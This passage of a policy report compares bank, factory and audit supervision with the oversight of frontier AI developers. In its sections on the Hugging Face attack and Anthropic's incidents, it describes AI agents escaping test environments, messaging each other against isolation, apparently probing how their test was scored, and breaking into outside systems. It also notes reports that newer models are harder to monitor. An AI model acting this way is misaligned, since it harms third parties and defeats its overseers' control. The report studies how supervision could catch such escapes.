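Examinations also change the information that others rely on. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure revised their reported equity downwards 30% of the time, compared with 3% for banks that survived. Equity at failing banks fell by about nine percentage points of assets over their last five years, and around four of those points appeared only after banks corrected accounts they had already submitted. The examiners probably caused some of these corrections, though banks might have made others anyway.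 Corrections were more common after examinations led by federal officials than after those led by state officials, even when the schedule had fixed in advance which officials would lead.

Correia and colleagues point out that officials close banks based on hard figures for equity, but that supervisors help produce those figures. When nobody does this work, capital ratios can make banks look stronger than they are, as happened in the ninth district.

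### Two examiners, one bank

State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rating scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners often reversed the downgrades on the next visit.

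Because the banks were the same, the difference must come largely from the examiners. Agarwal and colleagues linked it to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. More lenient states also had higher rates of bank failure, but comparing states gives weaker evidence than comparing different examiners of the same bank.

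Having more examiners does not necessarily make them stricter. Kandrac and Schlusche note that Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency. The S&L experiment is compatible with this, because it compared ordinary supervision with almost none. An agency may need both enough people to notice problems and the willingness to act on them.

Individual examiners also differ. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) study how much ratings add to public information and what else influences the examiners. According to a summary in Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), examiners contribute insight that the public lacks, especially when they visit the bank or work near it, and an examiner's toughness affects how much risk a bank takes and how fast it grows. A bank can therefore be treated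 differently under the same law depending on who examines it.

#### Stricter examiners in a crisis

Correia and colleagues also used the rotation to study the effects of strictness. When the financial crisis became acute in September 2008, some banks were due for a federal examination next and others for a state one. The two groups had looked alike before the crisis. Banks that had a federal examination early were more likely to be marked as troubled, and supervisors then kept watching them because they had too few staff to watch every bank closely.

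The table shows the estimated effect of stricter supervision, from the 2026 presentation. An asterisk again marks an estimate that misses the 5% standard.

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time until a failing bank closed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the insurance fund, share of a failed bank's assets | 9 percentage points lower* | 22% |
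| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to end of 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

Strict supervision led to more bank failures here, but in the ninth district a lack of supervision led to more. The results differ because supervisors can prevent a failure while a bank is still healthy, by stopping it from making reckless loans. Once the loans have gone bad, a strict supervisor makes the bank admit its losses and closes it, while a lenient one lets it stay open. The lenient supervisor would therefore look better if judged by the number of failures during the crisis, even if the losses were still growing.

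The lower cost is the least certain of these results, because it rests on only 116 failed banks. Part of it may arise because strict supervisors close banks in slightly better condition. The fall in lending hurts borrowers, although some of the missing loans would only have kept insolvent customers in business. Hirtle and colleagues found no such fall, but they studied larger banks over a longer period, while Correia and colleagues studied mostly small ones in a crisis. Strict supervision may therefore reduce lending mainly when many banks are short of capital at once.

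### Inspectors in workplaces and factories

Inspectors in laboratories and factories, unlike those in banks, look for physical hazards. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not.

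Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and injury costs fell 26%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence of lost jobs, lower sales, worse credit ratings or more business closures, though a sample of this size could miss small effects. They used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, instead of the logs that companies keep for the safety agency, because an inspection may lead a company to record injuries more honestly.

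This is some of the best evidence that an inspection can reduce actual harm. But it measures the effect of an additional visit, not of the power to inspect, and it covers frequent accidents, whose causes inspectors know well. It cannot show that inspectors would recognise the conditions for a disaster that has never happened.

#### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

More inspections had much less effect on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to assign extra inspections at random to about half of 960 industrial plants, which roughly doubled the number of visits they received. Those plants became only slightly more likely to meet the pollution limits, and their average pollution barely changed.

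Duflo and colleagues explain this mainly by which plants the additional inspectors visited. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected were the dirtiest. It might visit such a plant ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The random visits often reached plants that moderately exceeded the limits, but the regulator reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. The manager of a moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from another visit.

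They then built a model to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. In the model, inspecting a plant the regulator had chosen reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. The regulator made its choices with poor information about pollution, and better monitoring could have made them more effective.

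Visits may work mainly when a bad finding has consequences, which would make the results from California and Gujarat compatible. This is an inference, since the two experiments also differed in country, industry and type of harm. This explanation fits the S&L case, where the missing supervisors were the people who could press a board to change course.

#### What other firms learn

An inspection can also affect firms that inspectors did not visit. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces fined above a cutoff, usually around $40,000. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study the effect on other nearby workplaces.

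After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's safety violations, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have complied mainly because they feared how their workers would react.

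Studies that only compare inspected firms with uninspected ones can miss this benefit, because a press release that makes both groups safer may even shrink the difference between them. The result may not carry over well to frontier AI. A local factory owner may learn about the risk of a fine from a press release, but the few leading developers already follow each other's incidents closely. Supervision can also work without publicity. Bank ratings are confidential, yet Hirtle and colleagues found lower risk at banks that got more supervisory attention.

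### Legal powers and supervisors' attention

These findings seem to conflict with the comparison of banking systems, in which countries that gave supervisors more legal powers did not have clearly better banks and may have had more corrupt lending. They conflict less than they seem to, because the cross-country index measured only legal powers. The ninth district lost nearly all its supervisors between 1982 and 1984, but their legal powers did not change, so the index could not have shown the drop in staff.

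The studies also measured supervision by different outcomes. Barth and colleagues looked mainly at how much banks lent and how efficiently, while the studies of individual banks focused on risk and the cost of failures. The strict examiners of 2008 would do badly by the first standard and well by the second, so the studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same supervisor.

None of these studies varied powers and staff separately, so although the evidence is consistent with the conclusion that attention from competent staff improves safety while additional powers on paper do little, it does not establish it. The bank studies come from the United States, where supervisors already have very wide powers. Bankers may listen to a supervisor's advice because they know that an order could follow. If so, the same number of staff would achieve less without the powers.

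The American studies also don't show that more attention would help where officials are corrupt. An inspector who takes bribes can collect more by making more visits, so extra staff could make corruption worse. The cross-country finding about corrupt lending may still hold in such places.

Hiring more staff would not be enough to make AI supervision consistent. Bank examiners have a common rating scale and long experience of bad loans, yet they still disagree about the same bank. Examiners of AI developers would start with less agreement about what counts as a dangerous practice, so their judgements could easily differ more.

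## Supervisory access to AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives officials more access to AI developers than the voluntary American framework does, but less than bank supervisors have. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, normally starts with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it requires and set a deadline.

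If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. The developer has to provide access by a deadline or face a fine. A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the technical details, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that a draft of the regulation would let the Commission demand source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves.

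The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk. A spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers, obstructing evaluations and other breaches.

Mondaq mentions a right to enter premises and interview people only for certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model, and not for the models themselves. A bank supervisor who wanted to know how a test network was set up could ask the engineer who built it. The AI Office would probably have to ask the company in writing, and the company would decide who drafted the answer.

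### The first requests

The AI Office sent two sets of information requests in August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they secured those models, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training content. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

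The companies may not have had to answer. According to Mondaq, requests to model developers are legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading reply. Every company answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Officials were still analysing the answers on 9 November, eleven weeks after sending the questions.

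OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had occurred in Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

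Officials were asking these basic questions four months after the first break-in. Developers have to report serious incidents, and the two companies had done so, but their separate reports had not given officials a full picture. In late November, signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk were still urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Evidence from failing banks supports the call for verification, since many of those banks corrected their accounts only after examiners had visited.

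The Commission has started to build that capacity. It is setting up its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Does the AI Act cover a test network?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applied to the summer's model escapes. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

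If the official is right, the Act would apply to Tolland's misconfigured network from the day its agents attacked a European company. Officials could then investigate, but they might have had no right to examine the network a week earlier, when doing so could have prevented the attack. The AI Office can partly make up for this by asking developers how they contain their models in general. Constantin reports that the August requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer that objected could still go to court.

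### Australia's proposal

The Australian proposal would avoid this gap if the eventual law follows the 10 November announcement. Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, including testing. They would also have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

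This division of labour could work, but in the American savings and loan industry, examiners who could not demand corrections achieved little once the supervisors had left. If specialists at the Australian institute find an open route out of a test network, someone at the regulator will have to understand the finding and act on it within hours.

The government has not decided most of what would determine how much officials see. Piper Alderman lists the open questions:

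- whether computing power, capability, revenue or something else will define a frontier AI company;
- what an independent evaluation must include, and how it will protect trade secrets;
- what counts as an incident, and how quickly a company must report it;
- how large the penalties will be, and whether directors will face them personally.

None of the announced duties expressly gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices or read its logs. An evaluator who can only question a finished model would learn very little about the network where the developer tests its next one.

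### Access by agreement

The British and American governments have mostly relied on developers' consent for access to their models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. Neither body can fine a developer that refuses access, although the American export controls of June 2026 gave developers a new reason to cooperate with the American government.

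The EU also depended on developers' goodwill before August. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that officials were discussing access with OpenAI but found it harder to get Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Under voluntary arrangements like these, a company can choose what it shows and which agency sees it.

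In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside it. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see how engineers run a test, which someone with access only to the model cannot. But the pledges create no legal duty, and their value will depend on who selects the evaluators, which systems they can see and whether they can warn a regulator without the company's permission.

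### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of which kinds of access matter. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems.

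Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Hardwareluxx reports that the models and datasets of Hugging Face's customers were otherwise unaffected.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers. METR analysed the agents' messages and reasoning, so OpenAI must have given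 it at least some internal records. Such records are much more informative than a finished model, but the investigators used them to explain an attack that had ended six weeks before they published.

The attack also prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. It found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the evidence had probably been in Anthropic's records for months. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

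#### What different access rights might have found

The table compares the two cases. Its entries are judgements about what might have happened, made with the benefit of hindsight.

| Right of access | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Written request for information | Little before 20 July, because OpenAI did not know | Might have prompted the search of old records sooner |
| Evaluation of the model | Its hacking ability and perhaps a tendency to leave the test, but not the route it would take | The same |
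| Inspection of the test network beforehand | Probably not the unknown flaw, but possibly weak monitoring | Probably the open internet connection |
| Continuous access to logs | Unusual messages and outgoing traffic, if anyone was watching | The same |

A supervisor with continuous access to logs, which looks like the most useful right, might not have identified the attack any sooner than OpenAI did. OpenAI's own staff could presumably read those logs, and they did not identify the attack until a week after it had ended. No person can follow 70,000 messages as they arrive, so a supervisor would need software that flags suspicious traffic and somebody with the authority to stop the test when it does.

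Written requests have a more basic weakness, because a company cannot report what it does not know. Virkkunen has complained that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and this was true of OpenAI between 9 and 20 July. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but even if they had, an honest answer to a request sent on 15 July would probably have lacked the information the Commission needed.

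An inspection before the test would have worked better for Anthropic, because a competent network engineer can recognise an open connection. For a flaw that nobody knew about, the inspector's most useful question would probably have been how quickly anyone would notice if an agent got out. The inspector could check the answer by sending harmless traffic out of the test network and timing the staff's response, without having to predict how an agent would escape.

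Such a check is easy to design now. Before July 2026 no examiner had seen a case like this, and an official with a full right of entry might have spent the visit looking into theft of the weights or dangerous answers to users. Bank examiners have a similar difficulty, since they predict imminent failures much better than distant ones. Supervisors of AI developers will probably be better at finding repeats of known failures than at anticipating new ones.

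### Staff, skill and pay

Pisonero Hernández reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's July figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models may cover a slightly different group. The office can also draw on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Panel members serve renewable two-year terms and mostly work in academia, so they can add expertise but cannot replace full-time staff.

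These numbers are less small than they look because there are few firms to supervise. If ten developers make models that need close attention, 36 people amount to more than three for each. In the S&L district that lost its supervisors, each supervisor normally handled up to three S&Ls a few years later. By that crude measure, the EU already has about ten times as many staff per firm. The comparison overstates the EU's advantage because a frontier developer is far larger and more complicated than a typical savings bank, and because the evaluation unit also does other work. Still, even the 150 people that Dagens PS thought necessary would be a small expense for the EU.

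With few firms to supervise, a team can also get to know each developer well, and when it finds a weakness at one, it can check the others within days. Officials who supervise thousands of banks have to ration their attention, and sometimes do so badly.

The gap in knowledge is harder to close. A developer's engineers have worked on their model for months and know which tests they ran and which they skipped. A bank also knows more about its loans than its supervisor does, but the supervisor can compare a borrower's payments with the contract and learn from hundreds of past bank failures. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, and developers and officials do not agree on what makes a test network safe enough. Supervisors can afford to watch so few firms closely, but they still have to work out what to look for.

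Different bodies also hold the expertise and the legal power. Britain's institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, well above the EU's figure, but it has no power to compel developers. In June 2026 Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that the US government lacked technical experts. Officials dismissed the head of the American centre, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days.

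Pay is part of the reason AI regulators struggle to hire technical staff. Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers. Dagens PS blamed the EU's rigid pay scales for slow hiring. The United States faced a milder version of this problem in banking. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress let several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary civil-service scale allowed. A similar exemption would help AI regulators compete for staff, though probably not for the best-paid specialists.

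### Yearly examinations and quarterly models

US law generally requires a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart. At that pace, a developer would release about four models between annual examinations.

Written questions are also too slow to keep up with AI releases. Fable 5.1 came out eight days after the AI Office sent its first requests, and it had been in use for more than two months when officials were studying the answers in November.

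The attack on Hugging Face was over even faster, within five days of the start of OpenAI's evaluation. Examiners who visited OpenAI for two weeks at a random time of year would have had only about a 5% chance of being there on any of those days. They might still have found the weakness earlier or traces of the attack later.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking different things at different speeds, which would also suit official supervision. Supervisors could assess management and safety culture on periodic visits, because these change slowly. A new model or a serious incident should trigger an immediate review, and software should monitor network settings and other things that change daily. An annual examination would then mostly test whether the faster checks work, for example by confirming that alarms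 from the test network reach someone who can stop an experiment.

### Evaluators who stay

Officials or evaluators who work permanently inside a developer would not have to wait for the next visit. But after a year of sharing an office with the engineers, they may start to adopt the engineers' view of which risks matter. They may also avoid raising objections that would delay a release the engineers have spent months working towards.

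There is some evidence from banking that supervisors can become too deferential to the firms they oversee. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. These were opinions gathered after the crisis, and they cannot show whether supervisors based permanently at a bank were more deferential than other supervisors.

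However, examiners kept at a distance would lose the extra insight that Beyhaghi and colleagues linked to working in or near the bank. Being close by is probably a greater advantage at an AI developer, where much of what matters about an experiment may exist only in conversations and internal messages.

The prospect of a job in industry may be a bigger problem in AI than in banking, where Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that it made state examiners lenient. Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for one of a few developers or could do so. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. A long wait would protect independence but shrink a small group of candidates. Regulators could instead move evaluators to a different developer every year or two, although evaluators would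 lose the use of some of what they had learned, and developers would worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

A cheaper safeguard would be to copy the rotation of state and federal examiners at American banks. A second team with no ties to the developer could examine the same test network once or twice a year, without first seeing the resident team's conclusions. If the second team repeatedly found serious faults that the residents had missed or excused, the regulator would know it had to replace or retrain the residents.

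## Mandatory audits and the incentives of auditors

A law that requires audits leaves most of the checking to private firms. In nearly every industry, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. If the auditor writes a damaging report, the company may hire a different one the next year.

An auditor who cares only about money will shade a report (make it more favourable than the evidence allows) when V is greater than q times L. V is the value of the client's future business to the auditor, q is the chance that someone discovers the shading, and L is what the auditor then loses in fines, other clients or the right to work. The numbers below are illustrative.

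| | V | q | L | Expected loss (q × L) | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks | 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Shade the report |
| Frequent checks | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | Tell the truth |
| Few checks, heavier penalty | 100 | 2% | 6,000 | 120 | Tell the truth |
| Few checks, but the client does not choose the auditor | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Tell the truth |

With V at 100 and L at 1,000, the two choices are equally profitable when the chance of detection is 10%. An audit firm cannot lose more than it has, which limits the effect of heavier penalties, though they may be the cheapest remedy because they require no extra checks. If a firm is worth 400, even a 20% chance of detection gives it an expected loss of at most 80, so shading is still profitable because 80 is less than V.

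The calculation leaves out auditors who would never lie, and it assumes that the auditor knows the truth. In practice, an auditor can also save money by skipping tests, and an unskilled one may miss a problem.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered that the plants most likely to pollute submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

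The plants still chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that a plant paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

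Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, called backchecks, of 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later;
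- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made backchecks at some of these plants, which showed that ordinary audits were not very honest. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks put the figure at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that auditors made readings up.

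Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the auditors' incentives rather than from attracting better auditors.

#### Which plants became cleaner

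A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system. One common measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that waste water uses up. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, this averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average by about 43 milligrams, a real improvement that would still leave the typical plant far above the limit.

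The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The result also depends partly on a few extreme readings, since capping the highest 1% reduces the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

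The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. The regulator's leniency towards moderately dirty plants also limited the effect of extra inspections in the separate Gujarat experiment.

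Honest audits would have given the plants no reason to spend money on cleaner equipment if the regulator had never punished anyone. Under the old system, the regulator barely looked at the reports because it did not trust them. Industry had asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

In each year of the experiment, around 30% of plants submitted no audit report, some because they claimed the rule did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. A study of submitted reports alone would have missed them, so the pollution survey covered plants with and without an audit.

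#### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. With only 473 plants, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give clear results.

Some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. If auditors had been randomly assigned but not paid more, they would still have been tempted to skip expensive tests. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings as before.

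Two pieces of evidence suggest that the checks and the accuracy pay each had some effect of their own. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently experienced a backcheck at a plant under the old system also reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the second result tentative.

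Random assignment brought V in the earlier calculation close to zero, so a modest threat could be enough. An auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) in accuracy pay per audit, though some may also have feared losing their certificates. A government that copied the backchecks but let companies keep choosing their auditors would probably need harsher penalties to get the same honesty.

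#### Whether the reform lasted

The Gujarat regulator approved changes to its audit rules in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. The scheme keeps the random assignment, the fixed fee and the rechecks, but 3ie does not list the accuracy pay among the scheme's features. India's national clean air programme later encouraged other states to adopt the scheme.

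The reform's rules therefore remained in place at least until 2019, the date of 3ie's account. That account does not cover whether auditors still report accurately, and the rules alone are not evidence that they do, because the old system also looked strict on paper. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers who did the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

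The new system seems worth its cost if it keeps working. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water is about $7,300, but they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Official inspection of company auditors

The United States made a smaller change after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Audit firms had been reviewing one another's work since the 1970s. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others every three years, and it can penalise firms and individual auditors.

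The law raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. The American reform therefore gives some idea of what oversight can achieve when V stays high.

PCAOB inspections cover every firm that audits a listed American company, which leaves no uninspected auditors for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, therefore studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments kept its inspectors out.

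Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often than those it couldn't that a client might go out of business, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Lamoreaux found the same pattern in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Governments that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect accounting, so this evidence is good but weaker than an experiment.

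#### After a critical inspection

Researchers can also study the inspections by reading what inspectors wrote. American auditors have to judge a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. They must issue an adverse opinion if they find a serious weakness. By 2009 these opinions had become rarer, which could mean that companies had improved or that auditors had become complacent. One earlier study pointed to complacency, because only 32% of companies that later had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time.

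*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examined what audit firms did after inspectors criticised their internal control audits. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 2.0% at a firm that got little criticism (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% at one that got a lot (the 90th percentile).

DeFond and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that auditors issued adverse opinions merely to protect themselves. After critical inspections, companies that were misstating their accounts at the time became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, and those companies probably deserved one. Fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. However, fees did not rise significantly at the smaller firms, and inspectors do not choose audits at random.

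Inspections matter most for audits that a team expects someone to check. Large audit firms also inspect their own teams' work. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams can often predict which audits their firm will select and put extra effort into those, but return to their old level of effort after a good rating. When a team knows that an audit won't be selected, q is close to zero for that audit, however many inspections the firm carries out. The backchecks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they were unannounced.

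#### Bad auditors and the market

Oversight could also improve audits by driving out the worst firms. More than 600 small auditors stopped serving listed companies after the 2002 law. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that the firms that left had done worse audits than those that stayed. The study judged quality partly by whether a firm had avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules. But a firm might leave only because it dislikes oversight, even if its audits are sound.

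*Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, looked instead at the clients' accounts. It measured signs of manipulated profits and how likely clients were to correct their accounts later, and did not find that the audit firms that left had been worse than the small firms that replaced them. There is therefore much stronger evidence that inspections changed the work of the remaining auditors than that they improved the market by removing bad ones.

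Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams (2020), in *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, also counted 388 firms that entered the market between 2004 and 2017 and had never audited a listed company before. These firms' clients were more likely to misstate their accounts, inspectors found more faults in the firms' work, and the firms put less effort into each audit. The same problems could arise in any industry where a new law suddenly creates demand for auditors, since most of them will be inexperienced at first.

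Clients do little to punish a bad auditor. Lennox and Pittman (2010), cited by DeFond and Lennox, found that American audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports. A company that wants a lenient auditor may not mind such a report. Most of L must therefore come from official penalties and from the firms themselves, which consider inspection results when setting pay and promotions.

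Lenders seem to value the oversight more than clients do. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff found that companies increased their long-term debt by 11.5% and investment by 10.9% after their auditors were inspected. The effect was stronger for companies that had trouble raising money. This suggests that lenders trusted the accounts more, though it does not directly show that the accounts had become more accurate.

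### Factory audits for foreign brands

Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used records of nearly 17,000 such audits to study what affects how many violations auditors report.

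Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The result on payment fits the calculation about V. The results on training and experience have little to do with dishonesty and suggest that some auditors do not notice problems.

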